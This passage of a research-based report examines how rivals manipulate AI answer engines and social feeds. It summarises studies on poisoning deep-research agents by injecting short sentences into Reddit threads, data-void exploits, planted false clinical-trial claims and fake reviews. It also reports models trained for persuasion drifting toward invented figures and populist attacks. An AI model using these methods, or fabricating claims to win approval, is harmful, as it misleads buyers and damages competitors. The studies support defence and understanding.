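The articles promoted or described their subjects, and none attacked anyone. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* also notes that none of the topics was a real brand or product. The experiment shows how an accusation could get into an AI answer, but not whether an engine would repeat one about an established company.

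### Thirteen words in someone else's thread

Alder may not need to write a whole article. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos kept turning up in them. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, user-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what three open-source agents retrieved.

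The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add a sentence of about 13 words to one page that came up often for the topic. They posted nothing on the web. In one example, the added sentence appeared under a Reddit thread about food in Austin and recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product or business.

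Longer pages gave little protection. In another version, the researchers added a passage of about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, so that it made up at most 4% of the text retrieved. When an agent received the passage, its report still named the invented entity 30% to 53% of the time.

The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and commercial agents choose sources differently. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI's version. Still, moderators of medical-supplement forums on Reddit reported real attacks of this kind after a draft of the study appeared. Zhang and colleagues then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

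All of these attacks promoted something, and an accusation would probably be harder to plant. Adding Sol Azteca to a list of good restaurants contradicts nothing else in the context, but a comment that the Birch overheats conflicts with reviewers who filmed for an hour without trouble. The type of recommendation also mattered. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports whose agents had received the text, and the researchers suspect that the models are more sceptical about unknown investments. The models may be similarly careful with serious accusations, but the researchers didn't test this.

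### How far an established name protects a rival

Sissons concludes that negative GEO "is not easily scalable", and independent studies support the view that well-known companies are hard to damage. Liu and colleagues found that their articles had little effect on answers to the question about programmers, where engines had plenty of other pages to use, but they caution that the three topics also differed in other ways. In Chen and Koudas's data, outside pages also seemed to matter much more for small software vendors than for well-known internet providers.

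Tang and colleagues asked AI assistants whether two clients of the Chinese promotion network, a stock adviser and a maker of face masks, were reliable. In 18% of the 50 answers, the assistant cited an article in which the network defended its client. But 19 of the 25 answers about the stock adviser mentioned that a regulator had penalised it. Planted praise mostly failed to hide this well-documented fault, so planted accusations will probably also have trouble hiding a rival's well-documented quality.

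But engines answer specific questions, and even a famous brand has aspects that nobody has written about. Researchers call a subject with almost no reliable coverage a data void. An attacker can create one. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with two kinds of harmless test. One uses an invented term, such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", and published pages that define it. The other adds a false detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. A real attacker would then spread the term or rumour on social media so that people ask an AI about it.

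Alder could do this by complaining on forums about "Birch shutter fade", a fault that doesn't exist. Thousands of good reviews of the Birch would not mention shutter fade, so anyone who looked it up would find mostly Alder's pages. The attack takes more effort than a single post, because Alder must also get people to ask about the fault. This would be easier in the weeks before a new Birch goes on sale, when no independent reviewer has tested the camera.

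### Who writes fake reviews, and when

Review sites offer the best field evidence on who attacks rivals. They also have a feature that favours attacks. If a product has $n$ reviews with an average of $m$ stars, the number of extra reviews of $r$ stars needed to move the average to $t$ is

$$k = n\,\frac{t-m}{r-t} .$$

Suppose Alder and Birch have 60 reviews each. Raising Alder's average from 4.0 to 4.5 stars takes 60 five-star reviews. Lowering Birch's from 4.5 to 4.0 takes only 10 one-star reviews, because a one-star review is much further from the average than a five-star review.

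If half a star is worth the same to both companies and all fake reviews cost the same, the attack costs one-sixth as much. In the share model, that makes it the better use of money when there are fewer than seven equal competitors. With more, too much of the gain goes to the other companies. Having many reviews also protects the target. If Birch had 6,000 reviews instead of 60, Alder would need 1,000 fake ones.

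Ratings affect sales, at least for small businesses. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Luca, 2011) found that an extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%, and that the effect came from independent restaurants.

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found a way to detect fake reviews without identifying individual ones. They compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, which made faking one much more expensive. Worse reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia could be due to fakes or just to different guests, so the researchers checked whether the difference depended on who owned the hotel next door.

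Hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, when that competitor was an independent hotel with a small owner. These independent hotels also had more good reviews on TripAdvisor themselves. A small owner keeps all the profit from a fake review, while a chain risks a scandal that would hurt every hotel with its name. The results suggest that the same businesses promoted themselves and attacked their neighbours with fake reviews.

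Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied Boston-area restaurants, using the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants had more suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and more suspicious bad reviews when they faced more competition from independent restaurants serving similar food. Chains were less involved in faking reviews. Restaurants therefore seem to fake praise for themselves when their reputation is weak and to fake bad reviews of close competitors when they feel threatened by them.

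This only appears to contradict the theory that more competitors mean less sabotage. Two Thai restaurants on the same street, or two hotels within walking distance, compete directly, like the two makers of lightweight cameras, so the attacker gains more of the business the victim loses.

Both studies rely on patterns across many businesses, and neither shows who wrote a particular review. Yelp's filter removes some honest reviews and misses some fakes, and an angry customer can write the same one-star review as a competitor. The evidence is still fairly convincing because two different methods point to the same kind of attacker.

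Language models have since made it easier to write convincing fakes. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. People were suspicious of positive reviews but especially bad at recognising fake negative ones. That gives attacks an advantage over self-promotion wherever readers have only the text to judge by. The study didn't measure how common machine-written attacks are. Alder would also still have to buy a Birch for each fake review on a site that requires proof of purchase.

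### Removing a rival with a false copyright notice

A copyright notice can get Birch's page removed from search results or taken offline. Under a 1998 US law, a search engine or web host can avoid liability for other people's copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when a rights holder complains. This gives it good reason to remove the material before checking the complaint. A page that Google drops from its index also disappears from Google's AI answers.

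Urban and Quilter (2006), in *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?*, examined notices sent to Google in the law's early years and found that 57% of those demanding the removal of search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. The figure doesn't measure how many of these complaints were dishonest. Many may have been justified, since competitors do copy each other's photographs and product descriptions.

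Google made a much more specific accusation in November 2023, when it sued two men in Vietnam and unnamed associates in federal court in California. According to its complaint, they used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, some of them in the names of well-known companies. Google said the group appeared to be connected to websites that sold printed T-shirts, and that it wanted competing sellers removed from the search results. These are one party's claims, but Google could see the accounts, the notices and the removals.

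The scale of the campaign also makes sense in the share model. Removing one of thousands of T-shirt sellers would gain the attacker almost nothing, because all the remaining sellers would share the benefit. An attacker that can send notices in bulk also removes many of the sellers who would otherwise share it.

### Getting a rival punished

Alder can also make Birch look like a cheat by planting fake praise for Birch's product. *Prime and Punishment* (2018), an article on the technology site The Verge, tells the story of Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. Someone planted 16 five-star reviews on one of his scopes overnight, and many of them described a different product. He reported them to Amazon, which removed most of them. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews and suspended his account.

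Mass reporting works similarly. Many accounts report the same post or seller for breaking a rule, and an automated system or a hurried moderator treats the number of reports as evidence. In 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had used false reports against critics of the government. The motive was political, but a company could use the same method against a competitor's listing.

Spam links are the oldest version of this trick in search. Links from other websites help a page rank, so many companies bought them. In 2012, Google released an update called Penguin that lowered the rank of websites with manipulative links. Alder could then order thousands of bad links to Birch's website and hope that Google would blame Birch. Google had earlier told website owners that a competitor could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. That year it changed this to say that it works hard to prevent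 such harm, and it gave owners a tool to disown links. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly ignored spam links instead of demoting the whole website.

The success rate of link attacks is hard to estimate because most of the evidence comes from site owners who noticed strange links and then lost traffic, and an unrelated change in Google's ranking could have caused the same drop. But any system that penalises a company for something its competitors can fake is vulnerable to this kind of attack. That includes answer engines if their models treat a brand less favourably because someone planted a clumsy instruction in its favour, as in the earbud experiment described earlier.

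Competitors could send false notices and order spam links more than ten years before Nestaas and colleagues ran their experiments. These cases contradict their view that traditional SEO, unlike their own attacks, had no clear way to push a rival down. They are right about text, because when a ranker judged pages separately, an attacker had to use complaints, links or reviews. Answer engines added text as another method.

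### What GEO agencies have done to rivals

The clearest evidence on commercial practice comes from China, where the consumer-rights broadcast mentioned earlier exposed agencies that "poison" AI answers. This evidence is mostly about planting praise for clients. In HK01's *315晚會｜AI搜索造假成產業鏈！GEO技術變投毒工具 假產品能上榜*, the operator of one GEO system says companies pay because an AI answer about phones has five places, or ten at most, and a brand that spends over a hundred million yuan a year on advertising can afford a few million for "poison". He uses this scarcity to sell places to clients and doesn't offer to push anyone else out.

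Agencies offer to get rid of criticism. The business reporter 陈 (2026), in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, asked a leading GEO company whether it could deal with negative information in AI answers. Its representative said it could cover complaints such as slow service with a lot of positive content and, if the client authorised it, file complaints to have the original posts deleted. The company insisted that its articles contain no false information. Even so, a customer who truthfully reported slow service could lose their post, and buyers would lose a useful warning. The direct victim is the critic, but a competitor with better service would also suffer.

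Judging by the titles that Tang and colleagues collected, this trade seems to focus more on praising clients than on attacking rivals. Of the 28,317 ranking and recommendation articles that the network's main Bilibili accounts published in 2026, 63% promised a numbered ranking in the title. Only 8% had a title that warned about or exposed something, up from 3% in 2021, and 2% had one that compared products head to head, down from 4%. Some of the warnings may target a competitor, while others probably just catch the reader's attention before recommending the client. Titles are only a rough guide, because they don't show what the articles say about other brands.

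One campaign did start to attack other people's rankings. The network had promoted a client's bicycle brand for two years, often as the "king" of a made-up hierarchy of manufacturers. In early September 2026, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms, mostly supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. The hierarchy didn't always help the client. Google's AI Overviews named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

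Liu and colleagues also surveyed 13 GEO providers in China and English-speaking countries. They found providers offering to track AI answers, write content, post it on several sites, adapt it to particular platforms and supply brand data. They recorded none offering to attack competitors, though few agencies would advertise such a service.

*AI投毒产业链揭秘*, a post by the blogger 楼下便利店 (2026), is the one lead on something closer to sabotage. It refers to a Shanghai police case, supposedly the first in China, over the use of AI to spread false and damaging stories about car companies. The headline also mentions a product that attracted a hundred fake reviews before its release. A self-published post is weak evidence for either story. Even if the police case is as described, the culprits may have wanted clicks or money from readers and had no connection to a competing carmaker.

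## Competing for engagement and space in social media feeds

A false story about a carmaker can be profitable even if no competitor ordered it, because feeds give more space to posts that people react to. Its author can see the reactions within hours and use them to write the next story. Language models speed up this process and make it cheap to fill a feed with posts, whether or not any single post does well.

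### How reactions become a score

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest feed to study because it released its ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported. According to X, its For You feed uses the kind of weighted sum described earlier, with a model based on Grok predicting each user's reactions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{reaction } k) .$$

In *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the Substack author codepointer counts 18 predicted probabilities and one other quantity in X's code. Four of these have negative weights, so a post loses points if, for example, it is likely to get its author blocked.

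Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50 (these weights are made up). Alder's careful lens video has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a block, so it scores 0.055. A clip mocking the Birch has chances of 5%, 1% and 0.1% for the same actions, so it scores 0.10. If twice as many people would block Alder over the clip, it would score 0.05, below the lens video.

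On codepointer's reading, X gives a post the same score regardless of which posts it competes with. Alder's clip can therefore displace Birch's latest video by scoring higher, but it can't directly change that video's score. In an answer engine that processes both companies' pages together, Alder's page could directly affect how Birch's is assessed.

### Generating variants and keeping the winners

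People who post generated text to a feed can quickly see how many users responded, which answer engines mostly don't show. Alder can have a model write twenty captions for the same video, post them to different audiences and compare the likes that evening. It then gives the best captions back to the model as examples, or trains the model on them, and asks for twenty more. Nobody has to know why a caption worked for this process to continue. If exaggeration gets more likes, the captions will become more exaggerated over successive rounds, even if Alder never asked for that.

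Like rates come in quickly but are noisy. Alder needs about 6,700 views of each caption, or 135,000 for all twenty, to distinguish a 5% like rate from a 4% one by the usual statistical standards. If all twenty captions had a true like rate of 4% and got 500 views each, the best would show about 5.6% by luck alone. Large accounts can therefore run this loop properly, but small ones will often copy captions that did well by chance.

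A cheaper option is to replace the audience with a language model that plays the part of the users.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used such simulated audiences to study how competition affects a model. In three separate contests, a model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each contest had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the model to be persuasive and to stay faithful to the source.

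For each source text, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o mini then played twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, who read both messages, commented on them and chose one. The two published example biographies describe film characters: Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to produce the winner, including its reasoning. If $a$ is the source text, $m_{\text{win}}$ the winning output and $\pi$ the probability the model gives it, training minimises

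$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\right] .$$

The other method, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the twenty people wrote about the two messages. If $t_i$ is the comment of person $i$, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{TFB}} = L_{\text{RFT}} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right] .$$

A like shows only that a message won, while a comment can show which part of it worked.

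The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had each compete against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no gain. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for misleading sales pitches, and for campaign statements and posts with figures that weren't in the source text.

| Contest | Model | Wins, rejection fine-tuning | Wins, text feedback | Problem messages before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
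|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to about 30% with Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% with Llama. In one example, the untrained model's statement described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the statements from both trained versions described him as opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal behaviour became slightly more common but stayed below 2%.

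The best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, for Qwen trained with text feedback. The count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, an increase too large to put down to chance. But "disinformation" here means any number in a post that isn't in the source article, so a false statement without a number would not count. In El and Zou's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

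Other headline figures need careful reading because they combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The sales figure also comes from a simulation with no real purchases, in which simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

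Only some of the results fit the idea of a bargain, in which a model wins more by behaving worse. Qwen's pitches hardly won more often after training, yet the number of misleading ones rose from about nine to about fifteen, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer invented figures. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare facts such as age and income, the gains in wins remained, and populism and misleading pitches still increased. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

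### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou tested one of the six pairings of model and contest on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the pitch by Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated shoppers' 55.9%. However, the statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them.

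Nobody ran the same test for campaign statements or social media posts. The participants in the sales test also couldn't check the pitches against the products. A real buyer who finds that a "silicone" watch case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and a real follower can correct a death toll in the replies. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in this way, which would weaken the effect. However, posts in a feed get most of their reactions before anyone checks them.

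ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included El and Zou's paper in its 2026 programme, but no one seems to have published an independent replication or formal reply. A replication with current models would be useful, because El and Zou trained two small models and used a model from 2024 to simulate the audience.

The experiment provides little evidence about demoting rivals, because each model wrote its message without seeing its rival's. A model could win only by making its own message more appealing. When a model did attack someone, as in the line about the progressive left, it attacked a political opponent, not the rival message.

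### Whether hostility gets more reactions

Studies of real posts suggest why a model might learn to attack political opponents. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word about the other political side, such as the name of one of its politicians, was associated with about 67% higher odds of the post being shared. Words about the poster's own side had a weaker and less consistent effect. On Facebook, posts about the other side also drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

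The method counts mentions of opponents, and not all mentions are attacks. One of the most shared posts in the liberal sample was a plain news announcement that Congress had impeached Trump. But later studies that looked at tone had similar findings. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that hostility to the other side was usually the strongest predictor of engagement with US partisan accounts in 2024. After the attempt to assassinate Trump and Biden's withdrawal from the election, expressions of solidarity became much more predictive. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that negative videos got more engagement, and that messages stressing division between groups got more than appeals to belonging. Fear was an exception, with 6.7% fewer likes.

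In two large datasets, negative or hostile posts did not get much more engagement than others. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative posts got less engagement in a sample of 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) tested 24 links between forms of hostility and engagement. After adjusting for factors including each author's usual engagement, the average link was 0.019 standard deviations and the largest was 0.067.

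Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted, since a post can be negative without attacking anyone, as a report on a flood is. How they adjusted for differences between authors probably matters too. If the accounts that attack opponents also have the most excitable followers, a comparison across accounts will count reactions those followers would have given anyway as an effect of the attacks. Rathje and colleagues adjusted for follower numbers, which would remove only some of this bias. Attacks on opponents probably help partisan accounts, but it would be a mistake to expect a 67% gain from adding a rival's name to a post about cameras.

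### What the ranking adds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people more hostile posts, not just whether people reacted more to them. The study compared the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more animosity towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by how much each user said they wanted to see them, hostility fell, though the new order may have favoured posts that users already agreed with.

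A more recent experiment, run on X in 2024, suggests that hostility is less useful to creators seeking engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile or antidemocratic political posts down some users' feeds and up others'. Before the reranking, these posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. Moving them down made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party after a week and did not significantly change how often they liked or shared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

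The published version reports a small drop in use of the platform. According to The Decoder, people with the less hostile feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, though ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see. A platform that earns money from time spent therefore has a mild reason to keep hostile posts high in the feed, even though the people who write them may gain nothing over those who write moderate political posts.

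Platforms have a much stronger reason to keep ranking by engagement in general. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and that these users spent substantially less time on them and were more likely to leave.

### An opponent is often not a competitor

In the camera market, Birch is both the company Alder might attack and the one whose videos compete with Alder's. In politics, the target of an attack and the competitor for attention are often different people. A Democratic senator who attacks Republicans is mostly competing for the attention of Democrats, and the senator's posts mostly displace posts by other Democrats or posts about unrelated subjects.

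Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) support this with figures in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They assigned almost 5,000 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and recorded samples of both feeds. Conservative posts made up only 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, so the Republicans under attack had little space there to lose.

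News organisations lost more, falling from 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one. Political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. Activists didn't have to attack newspapers to gain this share. The data don't show whether X demoted the newspapers' posts or whether other posts displaced them by scoring higher.

An account that appears in someone's algorithmic feed for a few weeks may keep a place there if the user follows it, leaving less room for others. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists afterwards, while users who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts they followed.

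Lowering a competing creator's reach directly takes something other than a popular post, such as organised mass reports. Alder's clip might do it indirectly by persuading viewers that Birch is unreliable, so that they react less to Birch's later videos and X predicts fewer likes for them. But the clip can also draw attention to Birch, and if viewers defend Birch in the comments on Birch's own videos, those replies raise the videos' scores. None of these studies measured how an attack affected the target's reach, so they are evidence that attacks can be popular, but not that they demote the target.

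### Taking space through volume

Flooding means publishing so much that one's posts fill the available space. It displaces every rival without changing their scores. In the share model, if ten camera makers each publish one equally good post, each gets 10% of the attention. If Alder publishes ten instead, it has ten of the nineteen posts and gets 52.6%, while each of the others falls to 5.3%.

Real feeds reward volume less than this. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Accounts that posted more were more visible, but less than in proportion to how much they posted.

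X's code includes such a limit. According to codepointer, each further post by the same author in a user's feed counts for less, down to a floor that might be 0.3 of the full score. Suppose the part above the floor halves with each post. Alder's ten posts then count as much as 4.4 single ones, and if attention is proportional to score, its share is 32.8%. Alder can raise its share back to 52.6% by spreading the posts over ten accounts, so the rule mainly reduces the reach of honest accounts that post a lot. It would hardly affect the Chinese promotion network described earlier, with its nearly 2,000 accounts.

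A chronological feed doesn't score posts, so it can't discount those from frequent posters, who keep their full advantage. In Pisani and colleagues' simulation, switching to a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts. But the simulation used historical post counts, and producers would probably post more if they knew that only recency affected ranking.

### When every producer can flood

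Whether flooding still pays once everyone does it depends on what posts cost and how much the attention is worth. Suppose attention is worth $V$ a day in total and each producer's share equals its share of the posts. A producer with $n$ posts, facing $M$ posts by rivals at a cost of $c$ each, keeps adding posts until the next one earns only what it costs:

$$V\,\frac{M}{(n+M)^2} = c .$$

With $N$ identical producers, each ends up publishing

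$$n = \frac{V(N-1)}{c\,N^2} .$$

If ten producers compete for $1,000 a day and a post costs $10 to make, each publishes 9 posts, earns $100, spends $90 and keeps $10. Suppose one producer starts using a language model that makes posts of the same quality for $1. Once everyone has adjusted, that producer publishes about 89 posts a day, gets 90% of the attention and keeps $812. The other nine cut back to about one post each and keep 12 cents each. Even if people found the machine-made posts only half as attractive, the producer using the model would still get 80% of the attention.

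When the other nine adopt the model too, each publishes 90 posts and, as before, spends $90 and keeps $10. The feed now has 900 posts instead of 90 competing for the same attention. The first producer to flood the feed profits greatly, but producers as a group gain nothing, and any producer who stops alone earns less. If users get tired of the feed and leave, $V$ falls and everyone is worse off than at the start.

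Producers spend less when the feed discounts volume. If quadrupling a producer's posts only doubles their weight, each of the ten producers spends $45 and keeps $55, whether a post costs $10 or $1. They also publish half as many posts as they would without the discount.

### How much of the supply is machine-made

Recent measurements cover the open web and audio, but few cover the major feeds. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. *Dream machine* (2026) cites industry reports that 56.9% of new independent songs in China and almost half of new podcasts in major directories were AI-generated, and that one company was producing 3,000 podcast episodes a week.

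*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated. The same detection method gave roughly 40% for Medium and Quora. Reddit's current share is probably much higher, because the estimate includes almost a year before ChatGPT was released and is now over two years old.

All these figures count what people publish, which may differ greatly from what others see. For example, a podcast with no listeners doesn't take an audience away from other podcasts. Some machine-made material clearly reaches people, since *Dream machine* also reports billions of views for AI channels that post fake political news on YouTube. But there seems to be no public measurement of how much reach human creators have lost to such material. Researchers could measure this with the method Agarwal and Sen used for AI Overviews, by hiding machine-made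 posts from some users and recording which posts they see and react to instead.

### Labels, limits and pay

Platforms mostly allow AI-generated posts but regulate how creators present and earn from them. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic footage since March 2024. In July 2025, it clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn a share of advertising revenue, whether or not they were made with AI. Its chief executive listed "managing AI slop" among the company's priorities for 2026, according to a trade report that *Dream machine* cites. TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI-generated content, and in November 2025 it announced a setting that lets users see less of it.

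In the flooding model, refusing to pay for mass-produced videos lowers $V$ for the flooder, which then makes fewer of them. It has little effect on a company like Alder, which earns its money from cameras rather than advertising. A label doesn't change $V$, and works only if people react less to labelled posts or filter them out. Labels that depend on the creator's honesty also give an advantage to those who don't disclose.

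Limits can also apply before anyone publishes a post. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

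## What happens when all competitors optimise at once

When every producer floods a feed, each ends up in the same position as before. The shrinking gains in *C-SEO Bench* suggest that rewriting pages for an answer engine can have the same result. But a model that reads ten pages together can also respond when they all make the same claim, which changes which producers win.

### Nine brands with the same clinical trial

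In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. The models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

It took little to change that. When a model chose between two products, an invented brand won about half the time if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. The researchers also added a false claim to the brand's description, saying that dermatologists had helped develop it and citing a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. This raised its win rate from about 4% to 73.3%, as much as an extra 0.17 stars would have. Sales pressure, such as a warning about limited batches, raised it only to 11.6%.

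In the main test, Chu and Hou added the trial claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands and asked for a single recommendation.

| Invented brands making the claim | Well-known brand's share | Share of each brand making the claim | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 24.6% |
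| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | 6.2% |

Making the claim raises a brand's recommendation rate, compared with a brand without it, by 0.802 when only one brand makes it and by 0.007 when every brand does. Leaving the claim out is no better, because in 1,414 trials where some invented brands made it and others didn't, the models never recommended one that didn't.

This is a social dilemma, a situation in which choices that are sensible for each participant leave the group with less than it could have had. Each brand has a reason to make the claim, but the nine together do best when only one makes it. Chu and Hou also call it a prisoner's dilemma, which is less accurate because the invented brands were very slightly better off when all of them made the claim than when none did. Unlike the four attacking products in Nestaas and colleagues' test, they started with no recommendations to lose. If making the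 claim cost as much as 1% of the recommendations are worth, adoption would stop at between six and nine brands, and the last to join would gain almost nothing. The clearest losers are buyers, who get advice based on a trial that never took place.

The well-known brand's recovery is also strong evidence that models evaluate pages jointly. Its share rose from 19.8% to 93.8% as a persuasive claim spread among its rivals, even though its own description never changed. If the models had scored each product separately, every rival that added the claim would have lowered the brand's share or left it alone. The models must therefore have given less weight to a claim that many products made.

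A company can therefore hurt a rival by copying it. If three brands had divided the lone adopter's 80.2% equally, each would have had 26.7%. They had 15.0% each, because copying the claim also devalued it. Imitation falls between displacement and demotion, since the first brand loses share to its imitators and its own text also becomes less persuasive. Most of that second loss benefits the well-known brand, so imitation has the same free-rider problem as an attack on a single rival.

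The models differed in how quickly the claim lost its effect as more brands made it. With three brands making it, GPT-4o mini still chose one of them in 78% of trials, but Claude and Gemini did so in only 28%. The products were also identical, which exaggerates the effect of wording, as in the CORE test. When Chu and Hou varied rating, price and reviews, these explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, and the brand name explained only 1.2%. A brand's fame didn't help if its product never reached the model. In a version where software passed on only the five products most similar to the user's request, the well-known brand was never among them unless a rival had added the claim, and rarely even then.

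### Whether restraint can last

Each brand in that experiment could change only its own description, and there was no later round. Companies that compete repeatedly may hold back because an attack today can provoke one tomorrow. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two providers of the same product who each decide in every round whether to manipulate the ranking. An attack costs $c$ and works with probability $p$. If only one provider's attack works, that provider gets the whole market, worth 1. If neither attack works, the providers split the market equally. If both work, they split a market that has shrunk to $\beta$, because conflicting manipulation makes the answer worse and users trust it less. Hu bases the assumption of a shrinking market on the earlier test with four attacking products.

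The average payoffs per round are

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad T = p + \tfrac{1-p}{2} - c, \qquad S = \tfrac{1-p}{2}, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c .$$

Each provider gets $R$ if both hold back and $Q$ if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets $T$ and its victim gets $S$.

Suppose each provider threatens to attack forever once the other has attacked. The first attacker gains $T-R$ once and then loses $R-Q$ in every later round. How much the later rounds matter depends on patience, $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.6, a dollar in the next round is worth 60 cents now. Restraint lasts if

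$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-Q} = \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2} .$$

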